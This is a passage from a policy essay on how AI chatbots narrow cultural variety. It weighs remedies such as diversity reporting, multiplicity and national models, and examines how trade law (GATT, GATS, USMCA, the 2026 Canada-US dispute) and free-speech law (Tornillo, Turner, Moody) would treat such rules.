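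A duty to measure and report diversity would also leave chatbots' answers unchanged, but it would show how varied they are. A regulator could choose 200 open-ended requests, have each company run each one 50 times in every official language, and publish the effective number of ideas or recommended titles. Outside researchers could repeat the test by sending the chatbots the same requests. Companies would soon learn to give varied answers to published requests, so part of the set should stay secret. The regulator would also need comparable human answers, which, as noted earlier, are hard to collect online. The figures would be imperfect, but regulators would need them to tell whether any of the other tools had worked.

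### Three proposals written for AI

Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, focuses on users instead of the national origin of works. Under her principle of "multiplicity", as summarized by the university, developers would show users several possible answers, or at least tell them that others exist. Users could raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, or ask a different system for a second opinion. She also wants people to learn enough about AI to ask follow-up questions.

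Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, can reduce some repetition. In a simplified example, a model compares time to a river 80 per cent of the time, to a thief 15 per cent and to a candle 5 per cent. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. The river falls to about 59 per cent, and the candle rises to about 15 per cent. Real models apply the setting to one word fragment at a time, so a high temperature can also produce nonsense. Raising the temperature cannot bring back a comparison that the model never makes, and researchers have found a lot of repetition even at settings that allow considerable randomness.

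Second opinions are also of limited use when different companies' models give similar answers. If their metaphors for time are as concentrated as in the test described earlier, a second answer will use a different image only about 28 per cent of the time. A notice that other answers exist is easy to add, but people may ignore it as they ignore cookie notices. Even so, multiplicity addresses the complaint about chatbots better than a domestic quota does. It applies equally to users wherever they live, and it does not require a regulator to decide where a story comes from. A developer could strengthen it by offering three clearly different answers by default when a request is open-ended.

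In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Gilad Abiri argues that chatbots should be treated as media. Like search engines and social networks, they determine what information people encounter and bypass the local editors and norms that used to govern it. Abiri therefore argues that laws based on measurable risks, such as the EU's AI Act, miss much of what matters about chatbots. Abiri considers the Digital Services Act a better fit and wants local civil society to help govern them.

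This supports applying discoverability rules to recommendations, where a chatbot does what a search engine used to do, but gives less support for applying them to stories. A chatbot writes its own material and shows it to one person, so it hardly fits the Act's idea of an online platform. A chatbot that searches the web might come under the Act's rules for search engines, but the stories it writes would still not be search results.

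Abiri also worries about a problem close to the opposite of homogenization: if chatbots tailor their answers to each user's beliefs, people may end up in increasingly narrow echo chambers. Answers could then vary widely across the population while each person hears only one point of view. A regulator that rewarded companies for giving different users different answers might encourage this. It would also have to measure the variety each user sees over time, which is much harder without access to users' conversations.

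*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes the most ambitious scheme. The title refers to a process in which AI takes over how people make, choose and pass on culture, until they no longer notice that it has. People will not complain about a loss they do not notice, so Sahoo wants rules in place before companies release new kinds of cultural AI.

The framework has four tiers. An index would track how much of culture remains under human control, and companies with large cultural reach would report their contribution to it quarterly. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minorities, would set binding priorities. Regulators would turn those priorities into standards, including audits of training data and payments to human creators. An international body would coordinate the rules and give small cultures a substantial vote.

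One part of the index measures diversity by dividing the entropy of AI output by the entropy of human culture in the same country, with a maximum score of 1. Companies would have to stay above a minimum score. Sahoo offers a proof that this prevents AI output from becoming completely uniform, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose human stories are spread evenly over 10 types and the minimum score is 0.5. Halving the entropy reduces the effective number of types to its square root, so a model could comply with an effective number of about 3.2 rather than 5. With a minimum of 0.1, about 1.3 would be enough.

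The 1,000 stories show another weakness. Suppose 50 of them were Canadian before the quota and 300 afterwards, and the index records only whether a story is Canadian. Its entropy rises from about 0.20 to 0.61, so diversity appears to triple even though the lost-dog plot has become more common. An index that also recorded plots would reveal this. The result depends on the categories, and the assemblies might be a reasonable way to choose them, since people can usually recognize clichés about their own culture.

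Sahoo acknowledges other difficulties. Assemblies may fix one official version of a culture, organized groups may take control of them, and many states could not afford to run them. A community might also decide that it wants more AI in its culture. If human culture became more uniform, the minimum for AI would also fall unless somebody adjusted the baseline.

Requiring an assembly to approve each new class of cultural AI before release seems excessive. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles. Sahoo argues that a new class of system can do no cultural damage while it awaits approval. That is true, but a complete ban would also prevent damage, and the wait would delay the benefits of systems such as translation tools. A government could adopt only the reporting duty and the audits, and would learn from them whether it needed anything stronger.

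### National models and models anyone can download

A state can fund its own models instead of regulating foreign ones. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the details of its training. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages.

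These projects resemble film subsidies. They can serve languages that a commercial developer would neglect, and a public funder can insist on good data and varied answers. But a national model does not automatically reflect national culture. Some versions of SEA-LION adapt models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch but may carry over the original model's tendencies. An independently trained model could also end up with similar tendencies if its developers use the same kinds of web text and reward the same kinds of answers. Just as a film fund reads the script, a ministry that wants variety should make it a condition of the grant and test for it.

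A national model also needs users. If most Slovenians keep using an American chatbot, a Slovenian one will be like a European film that sits unwatched in a streaming catalogue. Schools, libraries and public broadcasters could give it a modest audience. Still, it may be better to spend part of the money on well-labelled Slovenian texts and recordings that every developer can use, with the consent of the people who made them. That might improve the foreign chatbots people already have, although the state could not make the developers use the material.

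Regulators cannot sensibly apply output quotas or reporting duties to private use of models with downloadable weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy without going through a company. A novelist in Lisbon who uses one at home has no catalogue or customers, and nobody could check whether 30 per cent of her drafts were Portuguese without reading them.

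Quotas and discoverability rules could still apply to companies that run a downloadable AI model as a public service. A regulator could also test the model when its developer releases it. This test would be easier to repeat than one on a commercial chatbot, because a downloaded copy does not change from week to week. But any user can retrain the copy, so passing the test would guarantee little about later versions. Making the original developer responsible for all of those versions might discourage developers from releasing models.

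That would harm cultural diversity, because small communities can also use retraining to adapt a model to their own language and culture. A Welsh publisher could train a downloadable model on Welsh fiction without having to persuade an American company to support Welsh. Public money for computing time and editors would probably help that publisher more than a quota on the original model.

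## Would trade law allow such rules?

A Canadian or Slovenian rule on AI would mostly affect American companies. If the rule favours local works, the United States can complain that it discriminates against foreign ones, and trade agreements exist largely to limit discrimination. The outcome would depend on what the country had promised in each agreement, and partly on whether the agreement treats a chatbot as culture or as computing.

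### National treatment, step by step

Trade law imposes two main duties of non-discrimination. UNESCO describes national treatment as a duty to treat another member's goods, services and firms no worse than a country's own, and most-favoured-nation treatment as a duty to treat them no worse than those of a third country. Quotas and discoverability rules mostly conflict with national treatment.

A trade panel hearing a national-treatment complaint first decides whether the country made a promise that covers the good or service. It then decides whether the foreign and domestic versions are "like", which in practice depends largely on whether they compete. Next, it compares how the rule treats them. If the rule treats the foreign version worse, the country can still win by showing that an exception applies.

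Suppose a Canadian law reserves two of the five places on a streaming service's home page for domestic films. An American thriller that competes with a Canadian one for viewers could lose its place because of where it was made. A country that has promised national treatment for films would therefore need an exception. American producers and distributors would have a stronger complaint than Netflix, because a Canadian-owned streaming service would have the same duty as Netflix.

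A rule can also discriminate without mentioning nationality. A levy on chatbot companies with more than C$100 million in local revenue would apply to companies from any country, but if only American companies are that large, the United States could argue that the levy puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A duty to give varied answers to open-ended requests would be much safer from a trade challenge, because it favours no country's works and applies to every large chatbot company.

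### An exception for cinemas

The oldest of the agreements, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, covers goods. Article IV permits screen quotas, which Britain and other countries already had when the agreement was negotiated. A country may reserve a minimum share of screen time for national films, measured for each cinema over at least a year. It generally may not divide the remaining time among foreign countries, for instance by giving French films more of it than American ones.

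Article IV of GATT covers only cinema films. In 1961 the United States asked the other members how GATT applied to television programmes, and a working party failed to agree. It would be harder to apply Article IV to a home page, which has no screen time to reserve, or to a chatbot that names three films.

A streaming service may not need the exception, though. Most governments treat a streamed film as a service, and services come under a different agreement with much looser rules. However, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have never settled whether all digital products count as services.

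### What a country has listed

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a country owes national treatment only in the service sectors it has listed, and it can attach conditions to each listing. Only about thirty WTO members have listed any audiovisual services. The United States is one of them, but Canada and the European Union are not. Canada can therefore make Netflix promote Canadian films without breaching its GATS national treatment obligations, as long as the rule concerns audiovisual services.

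A country that leaves a sector out of its trade commitments must still treat foreign countries alike in that sector. The EU's quota favours one foreign country over another because it counts British series but not American ones. The EU registered an exemption from this duty for European works in the 1990s, but the exemption concerns access to broadcasting and similar forms of transmission, and a chatbot that recommends a British series does not transmit it. The exemption therefore might not cover a rule requiring chatbots to recommend European works, and the EU could not add a new one without the consent of other WTO members.

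### Is a chatbot an audiovisual service?

Canada and the EU both opened computer services widely to foreign companies. The list of sectors that most countries used dates from 1991. It has entries for data processing, databases, film production and broadcasting, but none that obviously covers an AI system that writes stories.

An American company could argue that its chatbot is a computer service because a computer processes data that users send in. A culture ministry could reply that people use the chatbot to get stories, songs and advice about films, and that the computing is only the means. Several EU trade agreements support the ministry's view. Their clause on computer services distinguishes an enabling service, such as hosting a website, from the content or core service that a customer receives through it. Online banking, for example, is still a banking service. By the same reasoning,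 a developer that rents its model to a bookshop sells a computer service, but the bookshop that uses the model to recommend novels is still selling books.

This reasoning is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which can both write stories and fix spreadsheets. WTO judges have held that one service cannot belong to two sectors. In a 2012 dispute over Chinese card payments, a panel treated the parts of an integrated payment system as a single service. If a panel treated a chatbot as a single service too, the chatbot's cultural uses could well be too small a part of the whole to determine its classification.

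A country's list of services open to foreign suppliers can cover services it never meant to include. The United States had listed "other recreational services" and insisted that it never intended to include gambling, but in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the entry covered online betting. Similarly, a commitment on data processing made in 1994 could cover chatbots.

The classification would matter most for rules that favour domestic AI companies, such as exempting Canadian chatbots from a levy or requiring phone makers to install a Canadian chatbot. These rules would probably breach Canada's national treatment commitment under GATS if chatbots are computer services, but that commitment would not apply if they are audiovisual services. The classification would matter less for a duty on all chatbots to recommend some Canadian films, because the duty treats Canadian and American chatbots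 alike. It discriminates against foreign films, which Canada did not list in its GATS commitments.

### Magazines in Canada, films in China

The first major WTO case about culture concerned magazines. American publishers produced "split-run" editions for Canada, which reused most of the American articles but carried Canadian advertising. Canada had banned imports of these editions because it feared they would take advertising revenue from its own magazines. *Sports Illustrated* got round the ban by sending its pages electronically to a printer in Canada. Parliament responded in 1995 with an 80 per cent tax on the value of the advertising in such editions.

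In *Canada-Periodicals* (1997), Canada argued that it was taxing advertising services, a sector it had not listed in GATS. The Appellate Body held that GATT applied as well, because articles and advertisements might each have features of a service but together made up a physical product. Canada lost because its magazines competed with imported split-run magazines and the tax fell only on the imported ones. A government that regulates an AI model on a disk or inside a device could face the same problem, because a measure can come under both agreements.

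Canada also had a cultural exemption in its regional agreement with the United States, but that exemption did not help it at the WTO, which has no such exemption. The 2005 Convention did not exist yet, so the case does not show how judges would treat the Convention.

The Convention did exist when the United States brought *China-Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009). China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import foreign books, films and recordings, and said this let it check content to protect public morals. It cited UNESCO texts to show that cultural goods carry values and so can affect morals. The panel accepted this general point and referred to UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity. China did not argue that the Convention excused a breach. It lost because the government could have checked the content itself without excluding foreign importers. The UNESCO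 texts helped explain China's concern about the imports but had no effect on whether its restrictions were necessary.

Another part of the ruling may matter more for AI. China had made a commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings, and argued that this covered only physical discs. The Appellate Body held that the wording was general enough to cover electronic distribution. So although technological neutrality helps a government that relies on the 2005 Convention, it can also extend that government's trade commitments to technologies that did not exist when it made them.

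A country that loses on national treatment can turn to the general exceptions, but these do not mention cultural diversity. GATT has an exception for "national treasures", such as paintings and archaeological finds, but GATS has no equivalent. A government could argue that diversity is a matter of public morals. It would then have to prove that its rule was necessary, and the complaining country would suggest subsidies as a less restrictive alternative.

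### Article 20 points both ways

Article 20 of the 2005 Convention is a compromise between governments that wanted the Convention to prevail over trade law in a conflict and governments that did not. Its first paragraph requires parties to foster "mutual supportiveness" between the Convention and their other treaties, without subordinating the Convention to any of them. They must take the Convention into account when they interpret those treaties and when they negotiate new ones. Under the second paragraph, nothing in the Convention modifies their rights and obligations under other treaties.

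The two paragraphs can work together when a trade promise is unclear. If France and Canada disagreed about whether "computer services" included a chatbot's film recommendations, both would have to consider the Convention, and it might decide the outcome. But if Canada had clearly promised national treatment for film distribution, it would still be bound by that promise despite the Convention.

Article 20 does not bind the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. In 2006, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute over genetically modified crops held that it had to take another treaty into account only if all WTO members were parties to it. Later rulings have been less strict, and a panel may still consult the Convention to understand what a word means.

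Article 20 could have had more influence on new trade agreements, because parties can write the Convention into them, but they have seldom done so. UNESCO found that only 3 per cent of the 269 trade agreements concluded since 2005, or about eight, explicitly refer to it. This figure shows that trade negotiators pay the Convention little attention, but it understates the legal protection for culture. An agreement can exempt culture entirely without mentioning the Convention, while a reference in a preamble may only influence how a panel reads the rest of the text. Governments can also list reservations for particular policies or decline to open a sector.

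### Digital-trade chapters

Newer agreements close some of the gaps that GATS left. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement, in force since July 2020, forbids members to treat a foreign "digital product" worse than a similar domestic one. The definition covers programs, text, video, images and sound recordings that are digitally encoded, are made for commercial sale or distribution, and can be transmitted electronically. An American film and an American language model both qualify, so whether a chatbot is a computer service or an audiovisual one matters much less.

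Without an exemption, a duty to recommend domestic films would almost certainly breach this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a generated story, which may not be "made for commercial sale" because a model writes it for one person on request. The rule also allows subsidies, so Canada could pay for a Canadian language model or a collection of Indigenous recordings without offering Google the same money.

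Digital-trade chapters also restrict what regulators can ask to see. The same agreement bars a member from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in the country. A regulator may still demand code for a specific investigation or court case, subject to safeguards against disclosure. The ban would probably rule out a law that made every developer deposit its recommender software with the culture ministry. It would not prevent a regulator from using test accounts or asking how often a service showed domestic titles, because neither requires the code. Nobody has settled whether a language model's weights count as source code. No programmer writes them, but a developer would argue that they deserve the same protection.

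These chapters are spreading faster than references to the Convention. According to UNESCO, Britain's 2021 agreement with Australia and its 2022 digital agreement with Singapore both have digital-trade provisions but do not refer to the Convention or include a general cultural exemption. However, the duties in such chapters vary, and a country may have protected its audiovisual sector elsewhere in the text.

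### Exemptions and their price

A cultural exemption can cover a whole agreement or only a few of its duties, and small differences in wording can determine which AI rules are allowed. Canada's reservation for culture in the original Trans-Pacific Partnership did not cover discriminatory requirements to pay for Canadian content or restrictions on access to foreign audiovisual works online. After the United States withdrew, Canada got the remaining members to sign letters in 2018 that restored its freedom to adopt both kinds of measure.

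Canada's exemption in the US-Mexico-Canada agreement is much broader. Under Article 32.6, the agreement does not apply to measures that Canada takes "with respect to a cultural industry", apart from a few commitments, such as one on American home-shopping channels. The exemption also covers the digital-trade chapter, so Canada can favour Canadian films on a streaming service's home page.

Its definition of a cultural industry lists businesses that publish, produce, distribute, sell or exhibit books, magazines, films and music, along with broadcasters. A streaming service clearly fits because it distributes films. A chatbot company does not obviously fit, but a duty to recommend Canadian films could still be a measure "with respect to" the film industry, even if a chatbot company has to carry it out. A rule about the stories a chatbot writes would be harder to defend, because Canada would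 have to argue that writing a story for one user is publishing.

The exemption also lets the United States retaliate with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect" if Canada takes a measure that would otherwise have breached the agreement. The United States can choose the product, so a rule about Netflix could lead to a tariff on Canadian lumber. Canada can therefore keep a discriminatory rule if it accepts retaliation roughly equal to the American loss, and it may ask a panel to decide whether the retaliation is equivalent.

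The table applies these rules to several possible AI measures in a country that has promised national treatment for digital products. It does not cover most-favoured-nation treatment.

| Measure | Does it treat foreign works or firms worse? | What the country would need |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service must recommend domestic films | Yes | A cultural exemption |
| Chatbot must recommend domestic films | Yes | An exemption broad enough to cover AI companies |
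| Domestic chatbots pay no levy | Yes | An exemption, and probably a cultural purpose |
| All large chatbots pay the same levy | Not on paper, though perhaps in effect | A threshold that it can justify |
| All chatbots must pass a test in the local language | Probably not | The same test for every company |
| All chatbots must vary answers to open-ended requests | No | Usually nothing |
| Public money for a national model | Yes | An exception for subsidies, which many agreements have |

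### The Canadian dispute of 2026

Canada tested how much protection its exemption gives when it renegotiated its trade relationship with the United States in 2026. The regional agreement called for a joint review on 1 July, when its three members could have extended it to 2042. According to Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China*, the United States blocked the renewal, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, cited a fear that China could reach the American market through Canada. Without an extension, the agreement remains in force until 2036, with yearly reviews. Culture was one of many US grievances, and Reuters' *Key U.S. complaints against Canada ahead of trade review* (2026) described others over dairy quotas, public contracts reserved for Canadian firms and provincial controls on alcohol.

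By then Canada had already made financial concessions. *Culture Off the Table* (Geist, 2026) notes that the government rescinded its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump threatened to suspend negotiations. *They Already Had Almost Everything* (Appleton, 2026) describes what happened next to the payments that streaming services were supposed to make towards Canadian programmes. On 21 May 2026 the broadcasting regulator set them at 15 per cent of Canadian revenue for large foreign services. On 3 June the government told the regulator to reverse course and promised about C$600 million a year of public money instead. A Justice Department letter of 17 July confirmed that the government also intended to abolish the earlier 5 per cent contribution, which foreign services had never paid because the courts had suspended it during their appeal.

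On 18 August, Greer announced that a deal would include "digital trade alignment", but did not explain the phrase. The talks collapsed on the night of 21 August, and American tariffs of 50 per cent took effect at midnight. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade negotiations* (2026), issued that evening, Mark Carney blamed last-minute American changes that he called "unfair, uneconomic". He put the value of the affected goods at roughly C$28 billion and promised to match the tariffs dollar for dollar. The statement did not mention French or culture.

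Carney brought them up over the next few days. By 24 August, he was saying that the United States had pressed Canada to change its discoverability rules and had objected to French-language labels (Karadeglija, *Canadian culture, French are fundamental rights — not trade irritants, Carney says*, 2026). *How the French language contributed to the US-Canada trade war* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by eNCA, adds subsidies for French-language culture and the role of French-language online media to his list.

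Greer called the language issue a "funny fake story" in an interview the same day. He said he understood why Quebecers wanted French-language content, but that the United States objected to making technology companies give part of their earnings to Canadian competitors. Two days later he told Canadian television that the United States had made no last-minute demands. The Canadian Press' *Trump's trade czar says U.S. didn't make last-minute trade demands* (2026) reports that he admitted American negotiators had asked about the Online Streaming Act and Quebec's Bill 109. He called the subject the "farthest thing from the redline".

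Both men had reasons to tell the story as they did. Breaking off the talks was popular in Quebec, where an Angus Reid poll found 85 per cent support, and Greer wanted Canadians to blame their own government for the tariffs. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, is the most useful witness, although she too represents one side. Appleton quotes her as saying that on the final Friday night "the Americans were still asking for us to remove those provisions", meaning the rules on promoting Canadian programmes. Geist notes that Canada's ambassador in Washington also confirmed a dispute over the amount of French-language content on American streaming services.

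These accounts can all be mostly true. The United States could have kept asking Canada to repeal the discoverability rules without being ready to abandon a deal over them. The ambassador reportedly said that no single issue caused the agreement to collapse, and steel, cars and limits on Canada's future trade deals with other countries were also in dispute. The evidence therefore supports Carney's claim that the cultural rules were under pressure, but does not show that they caused the collapse.

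Appleton argues that the grievance over payments cannot have broken the talks in August because Canada had resolved it in June. That conclusion seems hasty, since Greer was still complaining about the payments three days after the talks collapsed. The United States may have wanted a binding promise, because a government can reverse a policy that it has merely announced. Geist suggests that the Canadian government was willing to give up payments but not its power over how services promote and distribute culture. That power matters more to a country worried about recommender systems, but it does not fund the works that those systems are supposed to recommend.

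The American position then appeared to soften. *US backs off French language demands in Canada trade dispute* (The News International, 2026) reported that Dominic LeBlanc, the Canadian minister responsible for trade with the United States, welcomed what he called the withdrawal of American positions on French and Canadian culture. On 11 September, *Conversations on trade with U.S. officials haven't stopped* (Duggan, 2026) reported that LeBlanc had no meetings planned in Washington but had spoken to Greer several times.

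Canada did not withdraw its own concession. Legree (2026, *‘Nothing further to report’*) found on 22 September that the government still planned to abolish the streaming payments, even though the deal that abolishing them might have helped to secure was gone. Some members of the governing party have since promised that streaming services will have to contribute in some form.

U.S. pressure on Canada has continued. In October, Karadeglija's *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (2026) reported that a former chief negotiator expected digital issues to remain a source of tension and thought Canada should work with allies that have similar interests. Collins's *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (2026) reported that in early November an industry group representing Amazon, Google and Apple asked the White House to press Canada to scrap the Online Streaming Act.

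On 17 November, members of a parliamentary committee were still questioning LeBlanc about the collapse and Carney's version of events (The Canadian Press' *LeBlanc fields questions about trade negotiations with Trump administration* (2026)). Two days later, he briefed an advisory committee on the talks (The Canadian Press' *LeBlanc gives update on U.S. trade talks to Canada-U.S. advisory committee* (2026)). It was the advisory committee's first meeting since the American midterm elections, and the two governments had not yet announced a deal.

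### A breach is one thing, pressure another

None of these accounts mentions a ruling that Canada's discoverability rules breach a trade agreement. The United States asked for their removal in negotiations, but a government can ask for the repeal of lawful rules too. South Korea halved its screen quota before trade talks in 2006, although Article IV of GATT expressly permits such quotas.

Canada had a similar experience. After losing the magazine case, it replaced the tax with a law restricting foreign publishers' sales of advertising services to Canadian businesses, which fit its trade commitments better. The United States still threatened tariffs on Canadian steel, textiles and other goods. In 1999 Canada agreed to let foreign magazines sell a limited share of their advertising space to Canadian advertisers.

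In the 2026 dispute, the pressure on Canada far exceeded the likely legal remedy. A 50 per cent tariff on C$28 billion of goods would have come to C$14 billion a year if Canadian exports had stayed the same. Canada promised about C$600 million a year in public money to replace the streaming payments. If that figure is close to what the payments would have cost American companies, retaliation of "equivalent commercial effect" would have been about one twenty-third of the tariffs. Retaliation for the discoverability rules would have been close to zero, because they do not yet require anything specific of any service.

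The comparison has limits, because the United States imposed the tariffs over a much longer list of grievances and did not present them as retaliation under Article 32.6. According to Appleton, they were based on section 338 of the US Tariff Act of 1930, which lets the president impose duties of up to 50 per cent on countries that discriminate against American commerce. Canada could argue that the tariffs break trade law. But the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing.

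A culture ministry therefore has to consider both whether an AI rule breaches a trade agreement, which lawyers can assess, and whether the country could withstand retaliation over a lawful rule. The risk from retaliation depends on how much the country exports to the United States and what else is under negotiation. Slovenia has some protection because the EU negotiates for all its members. A small country outside any bloc might decide not to regulate American chatbots even if its trade lawyers considered the rules lawful.

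### The case for free trade in culture

Supporters of free trade can accept that culture matters and still object to these rules. In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that trade makes countries more alike but gives the people in each of them more to choose from. By this reasoning, a quota for Slovenian television would help keep Slovenia culturally distinct, but would leave a teenager in Ljubljana with less choice among Korean dramas, Nigerian comedies and American thrillers.

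Quotas can also shut out poorer countries. When France reserves space for European works, the remaining places go to the most popular works, which are more often American than Senegalese. There is some evidence that open markets have helped producers outside the West. According to UNESCO, Asian countries other than China raised their share of world exports of audiovisual and related services from about 6 per cent in 2018 to 21 per cent in 2022, while Europe's share fell from 39 to 30 per cent.

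But open markets have not helped everyone equally. Africa's share was still only 1.3 per cent in 2022, although UNESCO notes that data are missing for some countries. Nigeria's film industry makes about 2,500 films a year and reaches many viewers through YouTube, but UNESCO warns that international platforms capture a significant share of the value.

Defenders of cultural policy reply that the free market is hardly neutral. An American studio can recover most of a film's cost at home, then sell it in Slovenia for less than a Slovenian film costs to make. A recommender system trained mostly on other countries' viewers may then put the American film first. Intervention can therefore give viewers more real choice if it shows them local films they might like and would not otherwise have found. This argument is weaker when a rule fills half the screen with domestic works that nobody asked for.

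Most free traders prefer subsidies to quotas, because a subsidy adds a Slovenian film without removing a Korean one. Trade law also favours subsidies, as the exception for digital products shows. But a film that nobody finds adds little to anyone's choice, and a government that subsidizes it may reasonably want some influence over whether chatbots mention it. A modest minimum for works from any under-represented country, rather than only from the country that makes the rule, would answer much of the free traders' objection to quotas. It would help Senegalese film-makers as well as Slovenian ones, although Slovenian legislators might find it hard to justify sharing the minimum to their own film-makers.

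## Would free-expression law allow such rules?

A country's courts can still strike down a rule that satisfies its trading partners, because a government that tells a company which films to recommend may be violating the company's freedom of expression. Users have a claim too, since that freedom usually includes a right to receive information. American, European and Canadian law share roughly these principles but differ on whether a government may regulate speech to make it more varied.

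Each set of free-expression rights binds only certain governments. For example, OpenAI could not use the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, to defeat a Canadian law in a Canadian court. The American cases still matter elsewhere because they contain the most developed arguments against making a private company carry other people's work.

### Newspapers, cable television and Facebook

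In 1972 the *Miami Herald* criticized Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law gave candidates a right to reply free of charge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck the law down, although it would have let readers hear both sides. The Court held that editors decide what goes into a newspaper, and that they might avoid controversy if they had to give up space for a reply whenever they criticized a candidate. Lawyers call a duty to print such replies compelled speech. The Court later applied similar reasoning to rules on a utility company's billing envelopes and a St Patrick's Day parade. The US Supreme Court (2024) recalled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that supporters had said all three rules would promote more diverse expression, but that this "made no difference".

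Cable companies had less success challenging a 1992 law that made them reserve some of their channels, up to a third on larger systems, for local television stations. In 1994 the Court agreed that a cable company expresses itself by choosing channels. But these "must-carry" rules protected local stations whatever they broadcast, so the Court applied a moderate test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules that depend on what speech is about usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

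The US Supreme Court upheld the must-carry rules by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). The majority accepted that Congress wanted to preserve free television for the 40 per cent of households without cable, keep a "multiplicity" of information sources and protect competition. It also had unusually good evidence, with a record that ran to tens of thousands of pages after 18 months of further fact-finding. The rules had put local stations on 5,880 extra channels, about 1.2 per cent of all cable channels, while cable companies carried local stations on another 30,006 by choice. The companies suggested subsidies for weak stations instead, but the Court said that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive one available.

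*Moody* limits how far a government can rely on *Turner*. Texas had forbidden large social media platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it also said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their content standards to their main feeds, and that Texas could not override those choices to "improve or better balance the speech market". It added that Congress had wanted to save an industry in *Turner*, not change the mix of speech. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary to the result, but lower courts have good reason to follow it.

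An American government that wants more varied culture therefore can't justify its rules by saying that people hear too many of the same things, because the Supreme Court rejected that aim in *Moody*. It can cite *Turner* if it argues that a few gatekeepers threaten the survival of local film-making, but it will need evidence of the threat, and nobody has yet measured how many local works AI displaces.

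### Feeds that follow the user

The *Moody* majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond only to what users do online, without any content standards, which leaves a major question about recommender systems open. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment might apply differently when an algorithm just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made a human choice about what to say.

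A California law on "addictive feeds" has brought the first of these questions back to court. The law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their data or past behaviour unless a parent consents. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, reports in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) that a federal appeals court refused to block that part of it. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

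Judge Edward Davila found that the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds express anything. He reasoned that a ban on hate speech reflects a moral judgement, but a series of cat videos does not reveal what the company's leaders think of cats. In his view, the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. The ruling is preliminary. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that Davila also refused to suspend the law during the appeal. The state filed its arguments with the appeals court in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

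Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes Davila for relying on a footnote in which the Supreme Court declined to consider the issue. Other critics focus on users. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) argues that minors lose an efficient way to see lawful content they enjoy. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) argues that they have a right to receive recommended posts. Davila replied that minors can still search. That reply is weak where discoverability is concerned, because people cannot search for a singer they have never heard of.

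If higher courts accept the mirror theory, a music service that ranks songs purely by predicted plays will have a weaker objection to being required to include local ones. The Supreme Court once let California make a shopping centre admit people with leaflets, because the owner was not expressing anything by running it. But Davila stressed that California's law does not require platforms to share a specific message, and a discoverability rule would require them to add certain content. Netflix also chooses its catalogue, much as a cable company chooses channels, so a court could find that choice expressive even if the ranking alone was not.

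### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

American courts have not settled this either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, but the court was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. The paper contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law as though ChatGPT's answer were a publisher's statement. A suit over a shooting at Florida State University may test the question again. A victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject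 OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails, and because users have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Barthold said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he may have no First Amendment rights himself. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that without any protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Megan Iorio of EPIC took a middle position at the panel, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

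Iorio's position seems the most useful for a regulator. A developer makes a choice about speech when it decides how firmly a model should disagree with its users. A model's tendency to compare time to a river is less clearly the result of such a choice, since nobody at the company may have intended it. But the users' right does not depend on the developer's intentions, so a regulator would still have to justify changing what people can read.

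### Europe: a duty to secure pluralism

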